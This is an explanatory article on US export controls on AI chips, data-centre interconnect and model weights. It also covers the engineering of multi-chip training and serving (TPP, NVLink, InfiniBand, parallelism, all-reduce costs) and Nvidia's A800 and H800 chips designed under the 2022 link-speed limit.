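# Export controls on data-centre interconnect and AI model weights

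## What the controls cover and the terms they use

United States export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules on which advanced chips, computers and related technology a company may send abroad, to whom, and for what use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the general US rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The AI rules date from October 2022, and China is their main target. When it revised them a year later, BIS (2023) reasoned that models trained on advanced chips can help a state design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models in order to surpass the United States and its allies militarily.

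The export controls began with individual chips. But developers of large AI models need thousands of chips joined by fast links, called interconnect. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with suitable software and hardware can use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to limit both interconnect and weights. It set a ceiling on chips' link speed in 2022 and dropped it in 2023. It wrote a licence requirement for certain weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026. Other rules still affect interconnect and models indirectly.

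### Who needs a licence

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *General Prohibitions*, Part 736 of the EAR, a person may carry out a transaction without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. Ten prohibitions set out when a licence is required. A licence is BIS's approval of a particular transaction. A licence exception is a standing approval that an exporter can rely on if the shipment meets its conditions.

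The duty falls on whoever moves the item, whether or not they are American. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports (from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of user or use inside one foreign country). A Singaporean reseller may therefore need a US licence to pass an Nvidia server to a new owner in Singapore. Under "foreign direct product" rules, the EAR also cover items that foreign factories produce using US technology, software or equipment. These include Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The last of the ten prohibitions forbids anyone to buy, store, finance, use or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it, so a data centre can commit a violation by running chips it knows were smuggled.

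An exporter starts from the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *What is an ECCN?*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that every entry on the agency's Commerce Control List has one, and that the list is divided into ten categories and five product groups. In 3A090, the code for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components. 4A090 covers computers that contain those chips. The manufacturer usually knows the code; otherwise the exporter can work it out from the specifications or ask BIS. The list covers software and technology as well as goods, according to the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, so a file can have an ECCN. Certain model weights had one, 4E091, until November 2026. Anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported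 without a licence.

Each entry also gives reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. For most items, the exporter looks up the reason and the country on a chart. An X where the two meet means the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies (Census Bureau, *The Importance of Export Control Classification Numbers and Administration Regulations*, 2018). For advanced chips, BIS sets out the destinations in the text of the regulations instead.

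Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, but the rule is less obvious for software and computing supplied over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces how BIS has treated these cases. Offering software for download abroad counts as an export, but letting a foreign customer use it on a US server without downloading it does not. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud falls outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. So for most of the period since 2022, a Chinese firm could rent time on chips that it could not buy without a licence.

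### Item, destination, end user and end use

BIS can base a control on four kinds of fact. The first is what the item is, which the ECCN identifies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists the other three as questions for the exporter: "Where is it going?", "Who will receive it?" and "What will they do with it?" Classification alone determines little about whether a control applies, since an H100 has the same ECCN in Texas, Berlin and Shenzhen.

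After BIS revised its rules in October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University worked out how they applied to the H100, depending on the buyer's location and parent company. Any buyer in China needed a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Every buyer in Saudi Arabia also needed one, but BIS would probably approve a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud and refuse a subsidiary of China's Alibaba. In Germany, an ordinary buyer needed no licence, but a subsidiary of China's Tencent did, and BIS would decide its application case by case.

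The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change how it reviews licence applications without changing which exports need a licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though exporters must still apply for a licence. CSET's forecast of refusal for China therefore describes the 2023 policy.

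The German example depends on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. The 2023 rule applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. According to CSET, BIS had never before based a control on a user's headquarters. BIS called it an end-use control, though it depends on who the user is. Some doubt arose in 2025 about whether the requirement still applied, because BIS had stopped enforcing a later rule on the same subject. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it does, wherever the subsidiary operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The guidance also let "bona fide" data-centre operators go on using chips they already had, but did not define the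 phrase (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A true end-use control depends on the activity that the item will support. Under the rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a German-owned data centre in Germany if it knows that the centre will provide a large volume of computing to Chinese-headquartered firms. The chip, the country and the owner would not by themselves trigger the licence requirement. Such a control also depends on what the supplier knows, which makes it harder to enforce than a ban on a destination, because a customs officer can check a delivery address but not a cloud company's future clients.

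### Measuring a chip

Since 2023 the main technical test in 3A090 has been total processing performance, or TPP. To find it, take the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiply by the number of bits in each operation, do this for every number format the chip supports, and keep the highest result:

TPP = highest value of (trillions of operations per second × bit length)

The bit length puts the number formats on one scale. A chip typically performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the raw rate would depend heavily on which format the maker quotes.

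The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for users of its computing cluster, lists the H100 chip's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip skips certain zeros. TPP is based on the "dense" rate, without this shortcut, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832. The dense 16-bit rate is about 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives the same product. The 64-bit rate is 67 trillion, for a product of 4,288. Only the highest product counts, so the H100's TPP is about 15,800.

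Under the October 2023 rule, a chip that its maker designs or markets for data centres needs a regular licence for restricted destinations if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A second test catches smaller chips of modern design that have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. That area includes logic made with newer, non-planar transistors (roughly the 16-nanometre generation onwards) and excludes separate memory stacks. CSET suggests that BIS probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but added the density requirement to separate newer chips from older ones because the lower threshold alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards. A maker cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a processor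 into several small chips on one circuit board, because the calculation applies to the whole board.

A chip's TPP and density have to be calculated before it leaves the factory, but CSET reports that contract manufacturers (foundries) lack the technology to screen incoming design files for either figure, so they rely mainly on what customers tell them. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090 unless they can show otherwise by one of a few set routes. A month earlier, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to the list of controlled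 items.

TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, not how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore differ greatly in how well they work in a large group.

### Training, running and weights

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training is the search for good values for the weights. The developer's computers run the model on an example, measure how far its output is from the right one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over a huge amount of text or other data. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly because each adjustment builds on the one before.

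Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model, but a service with millions of users can need a great many chips.

NVIDIA advertises its H100 servers partly by their speed on Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model file is 140 gigabytes. The common version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model at that precision takes two linked H100s. The file also fits easily on a portable drive.

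### The case for going beyond the chip

BIS does not restrict chips for their own sake. It wants to limit the models that certain states can build and use, and a limit on chips achieves that only while chips are what the developer lacks. The argument for wider controls consists of three premises about how a developer could get round such a limit:

1. **Linking.** A developer that can buy only weaker chips can make up the shortfall by buying more and linking them, at a cost it can bear.
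2. **Location.** A developer that cannot import strong chips can train on chips in another country and use the result at home.
3. **Weights.** A developer that cannot train a strong model can obtain weights that someone else trained, and gains from them most of what its own training run would have given.

By TPP alone, matching a controlled chip by linking weaker ones looks easy, since ten chips just under 1,600 add up to one H100. But the ten may train a model more slowly because they lose time passing data between them, and how much they lose depends on the quality of the links. CSET suggests that US officials were worried about such linking in 2023. BIS responded by dropping the limit on link speed and tightening the test on the chip instead. So even if linked chips can substitute for a controlled one, there needs to be a further reason to regulate links rather than lower the chip threshold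 again. One reason is that a low enough threshold starts to cover gaming cards and old hardware, a problem that testing for performance density only partly solves.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has endorsed a version of the location premise. In 2023 it justified the headquarters rule by the risk of Chinese companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train models there. That rule dealt with chips a Chinese company would own. CSET pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent computing in somebody else's data centre, and the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November 2026 rule is meant to close such routes. (BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order.) Rented computing is an imperfect substitute for owned chips, because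 the provider can cancel the contract and Washington can hold up the provider's next shipment of chips, whereas Washington has little control over a chip already in Shanghai. How much this matters depends on how much capacity Chinese firms can rent and how easily they can switch suppliers.

The case for controlling model weights is that a model costs far more to train than to copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on this in its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on the weights of certain advanced models to a worldwide system of chip controls. The weights control covered only closed-weight models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. A licence requirement binds only people who would apply for a licence, so it hinders theft only if it makes developers guard the weights better.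 Anyone who obtains the weights still needs chips to run them, so the chip controls have some effect even after a theft.

All three premises depend on the chip limit being effective. If Chinese firms can buy restricted chips under licence, smuggle them in, or make equivalents at home, closing the other routes gains the United States less. The move to case-by-case review in January 2026 loosened the limit, and how much depends on how many licences BIS grants.

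### The main measures, October 2022 to November 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as growing "in fits and starts". The dates below are dates of issue or official publication.

| Date | Measure | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and computers for China and Macau, with a link-speed test | Yes, as amended; BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023 |
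| 17 October 2023 | TPP and density tests, more countries, headquarters rule | Yes, as amended |
| 5 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide chip licensing and a licence for certain weights | No; BIS never enforced it and removed most of it, including the weights control, in November 2026 |
| 16 January 2025 | Extra checks for foundries and chip packagers | Yes; BIS tightened them in November 2026 |
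| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of certain chips for China and Macau | Yes |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance that the headquarters rule applies worldwide | Yes; BIS restated the requirement in November 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese-headquartered firms remotely, and for chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Yes; public comment runs to 19 January 2027 |

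## How NVLink and InfiniBand make many chips work as one

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, and one chip could not train it in a useful time. Developers therefore divide the work among many accelerators, the chips built for AI arithmetic that Nvidia calls GPUs. Two kinds of network carry data between them. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins the chips inside one server or rack at very high speed. A scale-out network joins servers or racks into a cluster, but gives each chip much less bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second). Scale-out networks usually run on InfiniBand, a standard from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres.

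Developers can split a model across chips in several ways. A slow link can reduce the speed of one kind of split by nearly half while barely affecting another.

### Why a model has to be split

Training a 70-billion-weight model takes far more memory than the 140 gigabytes (GB) its weights occupy. Each weight also needs a gradient (a number that shows how changing the weight would change the model's error), a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages used to update it. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a Hugging Face guide based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, puts the total at 1,120 to 1,400 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB, so the model needs at least 14 of them before it processes any text. A model with 405 billion weights needs at least 81. Processing text takes still more memory, because the chips must keep many of the activations (the intermediate results each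 layer passes to the next) until they have computed the gradients.

Even with unlimited memory, a single chip would be too slow. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), two in the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and four in the backward pass, which computes gradients from the error. With 70 billion weights and 14 trillion tokens, the token count Hugging Face gives for a DeepSeek model, training takes about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 running at its full 16-bit rate of 989.5 trillion operations per second would need about 188 years.

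### What the chips send each other

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes gradients from a different share of the training examples. The chips average their gradients before updating the weights, so all the copies stay identical. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up data from every chip and gives each chip the total. Data parallelism needs only one all-reduce per training step, and a step usually covers millions of tokens.

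A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, saves memory by keeping only a slice of the weights on each chip. Each chip fetches the rest of a layer's weights just before using them and discards them afterwards. By Hugging Face's count, this raises the traffic per step from about two times the model's size to about three.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. A layer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, and each chip multiplies by its own part of the matrix. The chips must then add their partial results together, an operation called an all-reduce, before the next operation can start. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four all-reduces per layer, two on the forward pass and two on the backward pass.

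Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 67 megabytes (MB) of activations at each exchange. Four exchanges per layer make 320 in total, or about 21 GB for a single text. If a copy of the model processes 16 such texts in a step, its chips exchange about 340 GB of activations, compared with 140 GB of gradients.

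Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different chips, for example layers 1 to 10 on one chip and 11 to 20 on the next. Each chip passes its activations to the next stage, and gradients come back the other way. With eight stages there are seven boundaries, so data for the same text crosses a boundary 14 times, and the chips send less than 1 GB. The drawback is that later stages sit idle until the first activations arrive. Developers reduce the wait by splitting the batch of examples into small pieces that pass through the stages one after another. In a simple schedule with *p* stages and *m* pieces, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful time, or 22% for 8 stages and 32 pieces. More elaborate schedules reduce it further, but some of them increase traffic.

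Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks ("experts") in a layer and send each token to only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so a token's activations have to travel to its chosen experts and the results have to travel back. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all because every chip may have data to send to every other chip. It happens before and after every expert layer.

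### Which split goes on which network

Tensor and expert parallelism should run on the scale-up network where possible, while data and pipeline parallelism can run on the scale-out network. *The Life of a Token* (2026), an overview of the traffic that AI training creates, notes that developers often combine several kinds of parallelism in one run. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used a typical layout for a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They split each layer over four chips inside one server and the sequence of layers over eight stages, so one copy of the model occupied 32 chips. They then ran many copies side by side with data parallelism.

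Hugging Face measured how much performance drops when a model is split across servers with eight H100s each. Extending pipeline parallelism from one server to two lowered performance by 14%, while doing the same with tensor parallelism typically lowered it by about 43%.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, compares two ways to spread a model's experts over 64 chips. With eight H100s or B200s per server, this takes eight servers, and the standard all-to-all communication would take up nearly half of every training step. Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 chips by NVLink, so all 64 fit inside the scale-up network. Poor scheduling can lose part of this benefit. Nvidia engineers training a model with reinforcement learning found that their scheduler ignored which chips shared a rack, so groups of experts could straddle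 two racks and exchange tokens over InfiniBand. Correcting the placement raised throughput by 20%, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

*HybridEP* (2025) observes that developers run expert parallelism almost exclusively on high-performance clusters because the all-to-all communication is so heavy. They can design the model to reduce this traffic. DeepSeek-V3's router, for instance, sends each token to experts on at most four servers.

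### How fast the links are

Published speeds are easy to misread. Nvidia quotes NVLink in bytes and adds the two directions together, while suppliers quote InfiniBand and Ethernet in bits and count only one direction. A byte is eight bits, so a 400-gigabit InfiniBand port carries 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way. Nvidia quotes 1,800 GB/s for NVLink 5, used on its Blackwell chips, which is 900 GB/s each way. NVLink 5 is therefore 18 times as fast as the InfiniBand port, though comparing 1,800 with 400 would suggest 4.5 times.

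| Link | Quoted speed per chip | One way, in GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 3 (A100, 2020) | 600 GB/s, both ways | 300 |
| NVLink 4 (H100) | 900 GB/s, both ways | 450 |
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell: B200, B300) | 1,800 GB/s, both ways | 900 |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin, 2026) | 3,600 GB/s, both ways | 1,800 |
| InfiniBand, one 400-gigabit port per chip | 400 Gb/s, each way | 50 |
| InfiniBand, one 800-gigabit port per chip | 800 Gb/s, each way | 100 |
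| ConnectX-9 adapters (Rubin) | 1,600 Gb/s, each way | 200 |

The NVLink 4 to 6 figures come from Nvidia, which marks its specifications as preliminary. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s in 63 servers, each with eight chips and eight 400-gigabit ports, or one port per chip. The technology supplier WWT lists 1.6 terabits (1,600 gigabits) per second of scale-out bandwidth per chip for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia's ConnectX adapters can connect to either InfiniBand or Ethernet. Hashrate Index, a data site that began with bitcoin mining, lists a total of 102.4 terabits per second for the Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch, enough to connect 64 Rubin chips at their full rate.

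Until Blackwell, Nvidia's standard NVLink server held eight GPUs, but the company now sells a rack with 72. In the version with B300 chips, as Raffi and colleagues describe it, every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other at full speed without passing through a third. The rack's quoted total bandwidth is 130 terabytes per second (TB/s), or 1.8 TB/s per GPU. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia launched in January 2026, doubles the total to 260 TB/s. On 17 November, Nvidia reported that it had begun shipping this rack and that racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and other cloud companies, according to a Chinese business news item, TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*.

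The rack works only partly as the single accelerator Nvidia markets it as, because its chips get data from one another more slowly than from their own memory. A Rubin chip reads its own memory at 22 TB/s, according to launch figures in Tom's Hardware. It receives data from a neighbouring chip over NVLink 6 at 1.8 TB/s, about a twelfth of that speed, and over the scale-out network at 0.2 TB/s, less than a hundredth. Large data centres still need the scale-out network to connect their racks. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre has about 40,000 Rubin chips, which would fill more than 550 racks.

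### Adding up the gradients

The cost of an all-reduce is simple to calculate for the ring method, one of several in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. Suppose *N* chips each hold a set of gradients of size *D*, and arrange the chips in a circle. Each chip cuts its set into *N* equal blocks. As *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) explains, the method then has two phases:

1. Every chip sends one block to its neighbour, which adds its own figures to the block and passes the sum on at the next turn. After *N* − 1 turns, each chip holds one block that contains the total from all the chips.
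2. The chips pass these finished blocks round the circle. After another *N* − 1 turns, every chip has all of them.

Each chip has sent a block of size *D*/*N* on 2(*N* − 1) occasions, so:

data sent per chip = 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *D*

Nvidia's own speed tests use the same factor, as the code in a developer-forum post, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, shows.

For 140 GB of gradients (70 billion weights at two bytes each) on 8 chips, each chip sends 2 × 7/8, or 1.75, times that amount, which is 245 GB. This takes about 0.54 seconds over the H100's NVLink, which runs at 450 GB/s each way. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has NVLink that runs at 200 GB/s each way, so the same transfer takes 1.2 seconds. Over 400-gigabit InfiniBand, at 50 GB/s, it takes 4.9 seconds.

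These are minimum times, since no real link runs at its rated speed throughout. The example also assumes that each chip holds all 140 GB of gradients, which would not fit on an H100. In the 32-chip layout that Raffi and colleagues used, each chip holds a thirty-second of the model and shares only 4.4 GB of gradients with its counterparts in other copies, which takes less than 0.2 seconds even at 50 GB/s. NVLink switches can also do the additions, so that a chip sends its gradients once and receives the total, which nearly halves the data it sends.

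As *N* grows, the factor in the formula approaches 2 but never exceeds it, so a chip in a ring of 1,000 sends only 14% more data than a chip in a ring of 8. The number of turns, however, grows from 14 to 1,998. Each turn has a small fixed delay however little data it moves, and a faster link does little to reduce it. Hugging Face warns that this delay can begin to dominate from about 512 chips.

### Hiding the delay

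A chip can send data and compute at the same time. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer and works towards the first, so the last layer's gradients are ready early. The chips can begin adding them up while still computing the gradients of earlier layers. Software usually bundles gradients before sending them, because a few large transfers are more efficient than many small ones.

The longer the backward pass takes, the more of the delay it can absorb. If each chip in the 70-billion-weight example had enough memory for its own copy and computed at 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, one text of 4,096 tokens would take about 1.4 seconds forward and 2.9 seconds backward. An exchange of 0.54 or 1.2 seconds could overlap almost entirely with the backward pass, but one of 4.9 seconds would run at least 2 seconds past it, leaving the chip waiting for about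 a third of the step.

Now let each chip process eight texts before it exchanges gradients. The same 2 seconds stick out, but the step lasts about 36 seconds, so the loss falls to between 5% and 6%. A developer with a slow network can therefore buy back efficiency by giving each chip more work per step. There is a limit to this, because the total batch cannot grow indefinitely without each example teaching the model less. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), which presents faster software for mixture-of-experts training, points out the consequence for large clusters: past that limit, adding chips means giving each one fewer tokens. (Another approach is to exchange gradients less often, which changes the training method itself.)

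When Nvidia chips move data and compute at the same time, the computing slows down a little, because the software that moves the data often occupies some of the same processing units as the arithmetic.

Tensor parallelism leaves much less computation to overlap with communication. Each chip computes part of a layer's result, and the next operation needs the sum of those parts, so the chips can do no more work on that text until the sum arrives. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a strong data dependency. A gradient, by contrast, isn't needed until the end of the step, so it can arrive a second late without delaying anything.

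Experts have the same problem, since an expert cannot process a token until it arrives. The usual remedy is to compute on one group of tokens while a second is in transit, which takes complex software and enough tokens to fill both groups. In the Megatron Core paper, most of the optimisation for H100 servers consists of hiding communication behind computation. On the 72-chip rack, exchanging tokens is no longer the bottleneck, so the engineers worked instead on the ordinary processors, which could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

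### Interconnect in serving models

Running a finished model involves no gradients, but a large model still has to be split across chips. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 GB at two bytes per weight, more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. Developers can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely, but they also need memory for the text of every conversation in progress.

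Tensor parallelism requires two all-reduces per layer in serving, because serving involves only a forward pass. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 exchanges, one after another, to produce each token, and it must finish one token before starting the next. For one user, each message is only about 16 kilobytes, which even a 50 GB/s link carries in a third of a microsecond. The fixed delay of each exchange matters much more. If that delay were 20 microseconds, communication alone would take 3.2 milliseconds per token and limit the speed to about 310 tokens per second, however fast the chips were.

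Bandwidth matters when the system reads a long document or answers many users at once, because thousands of tokens then pass through each layer together. A commercial service has to do both well. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) therefore tests its exchange method with 1 to 4,096 tokens per chip, on eight B300s and on a 72-chip rack. The tests use the expert layers of two recent Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.

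Expert parallelism generally moves less data between chips than tensor parallelism when serving such models. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that in the worst case it moves about as much as a simple form of tensor parallelism. Once the experts occupy many more chips than the number of experts each token uses, spreading them further adds hardly any traffic. But if they spread beyond the chips that NVLink connects, some of the traffic moves to InfiniBand. A 72-chip rack appeals to companies that serve models in large part because it keeps more of this traffic on NVLink. With 288 GB per chip, a Vera Rubin rack has more than 20 TB of memory connected by NVLink.

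### How much speed the networks cost in practice

The standard measure is utilisation, the arithmetic a chip contributes to the model as a share of its theoretical peak. It falls as clusters grow. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on H100s with fully sharded data parallelism, keeping the work per chip constant. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the throughput of each chip fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many chips did about ten times the work in the same time. Each chip's power draw fell only from 658 to 620 watts, although the chips spent much of their time waiting.

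Part of that loss came from how the work was split among the chips. When Fernandez and colleagues added a modest amount of tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips, throughput rose by 53%, because the chips then fetched weights within smaller groups. When they went from 2 servers to 32 while keeping the total batch at only 32 texts, utilisation dropped from 40% to under 15%. A batch that small exaggerates the effect, but large clusters are generally limited for the same reason, which is that each chip has too little computation to overlap with the communication.

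Faster chips make the problem worse unless the links keep pace. The same team measured utilisation of about 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s, using the best split for each. The H100's 16-bit arithmetic is more than three times as fast as the A100's, but its NVLink is only one and a half times as fast. The H100 was still about twice as fast overall. The trend has continued. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that computing speed per unit of link bandwidth rose about 2.5-fold from the A100 to the GB300. *Mixture-of-Kittens* expects Rubin to have 3.5 times the GB300's 8-bit computing speed but only 1.67 times its scale-up bandwidth. Nvidia puts the bandwidth gain at 2 times, still well below the gain in computing speed.

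The 2026 measurements by Raffi and colleagues cover the widest range of machines, from one server of eight A100s to parts of four European supercomputers, the largest with 2,400 GPUs reserved for the tests. On the A100 server, communication took up less than about 10% of the running time. On a 72-chip GB300 rack, which has much faster links but also far faster chips, it reached 41% to 58% in some configurations. On the supercomputers, it ranged from about 30% with only a few servers to more than 60–80%.

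These shares are probably too high for real training. The benchmark sends real data over the networks but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses based on the chips' advertised peak speeds. Real software computes more slowly, and on one server an actual training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. The comparison between splits is more reliable. Plain data parallelism scaled badly on the supercomputers, in some cases falling below 50% efficiency at 64 GPUs. Fully sharded data parallelism and the combined splits generally stayed above 80%, except on the German machine JUPITER, where the combined splits dropped to around 75%.

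None of these experiments changed only a chip's link speed, so they cannot show exactly how a given cut in bandwidth would affect performance. They are still relevant to the idea of replacing each H100 with ten chips a tenth as fast. Under plain data parallelism with the same total batch, each weaker chip would process a tenth of the H100's examples in the same time. It would still have to exchange as much gradient data as the H100, because that amount depends on the model and not on the number of examples. Each weaker chip would therefore need about the same link speed as an H100, and the cluster would need about ten times the total network capacity.

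## The 2022 bandwidth limit and the chips built to fit under it

BIS issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached the limits for both arithmetic speed and link speed. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had the same AI arithmetic speed but slower NVLink. A year later, BIS judged that such chips could train models almost as well as the restricted ones, and it removed link speed from the test.

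### The October 2022 test

Part of the policy was already public. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes restrictions on Nvidia's and AMD's high-end chips that came to light on 1 September 2022. The general test followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), under the new entry 3A090. The entry covered a chip that met both of these conditions:

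- Its inputs and outputs could carry 600 GB/s or more in total, adding both directions together and leaving out traffic to volatile memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The 2022 rule measured arithmetic performance in nearly the same way as today's total processing performance (TPP). A chip reached 4,800 if it could perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Exporters had to use the highest figures that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure.

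The link-speed condition covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software setting that a customer could reverse would not have exempted a chip. It also added up the rates of every connection. Besides NVLink, an H100 has an ordinary PCIe connection to the rest of its server, which runs at 128 GB/s counting both directions, so less than 472 GB/s was left for NVLink. The condition had to exclude volatile memory because every AI chip reads its own memory far faster than 600 GB/s.

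BIS seems to have based both limits on the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip from 2020, which scores 4,992 on arithmetic and has 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

BIS most likely combined the two conditions because the systems it was targeting need many chips connected by fast links. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, describes the aim as keeping US chips out of Chinese AI and supercomputer systems with possible military uses. A separate rule issued the same day applied to supercomputers as whole machines. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has an arithmetic score of about 5,300, higher than the A100's, but it needed no licence under the 2022 test because it has no NVLink and exchanges data over PCIe at 64 GB/s.

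BIS treated these numbers as more than a temporary measure. In a public briefing that October, it announced that it would propose them in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both a computing threshold and a bandwidth threshold of 600 GB/s, so a chip could have any amount of computing power as long as its links stayed below that bandwidth. Nvidia announced two chips built to fit under the limit, the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 the following March.

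| Chip | Arithmetic score | NVLink, both ways | Under 3A090 in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No |

The scores for the A100, A800 and H100 come from *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, confirms that the H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic speed, which matters for scientific simulation, but this did not lower the chip's score, which is based on its 8- and 16-bit speeds.

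Nvidia could sell China a chip with more than three times the arithmetic performance of the A100 without a licence, even though the A100 itself required one. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, and that their performance in real AI work was nearly identical to that of the original chips. Goujon and Kleinhans report that Intel did something similar with its Gaudi2 chip.

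Whether the H800's performance is "nearly identical" to the H100's depends on how a developer divides the training work among chips. Data parallelism on H800s loses little, since the gradient exchange can overlap with the backward pass even at the lower speed. The slower links affect tensor parallelism more. If a server of eight chips trains a 70-billion-weight model with every layer split eight ways, and each chip computes at about 40% of its peak, a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 0.54 seconds of computing. The exchanges between chips add at least 0.08 seconds on H100s and 0.19 seconds on H800s. If none of this overlaps with the arithmetic, the H800 server takes about 17% longer, a much smaller change than Nvidia's 56% cut in link bandwidth.

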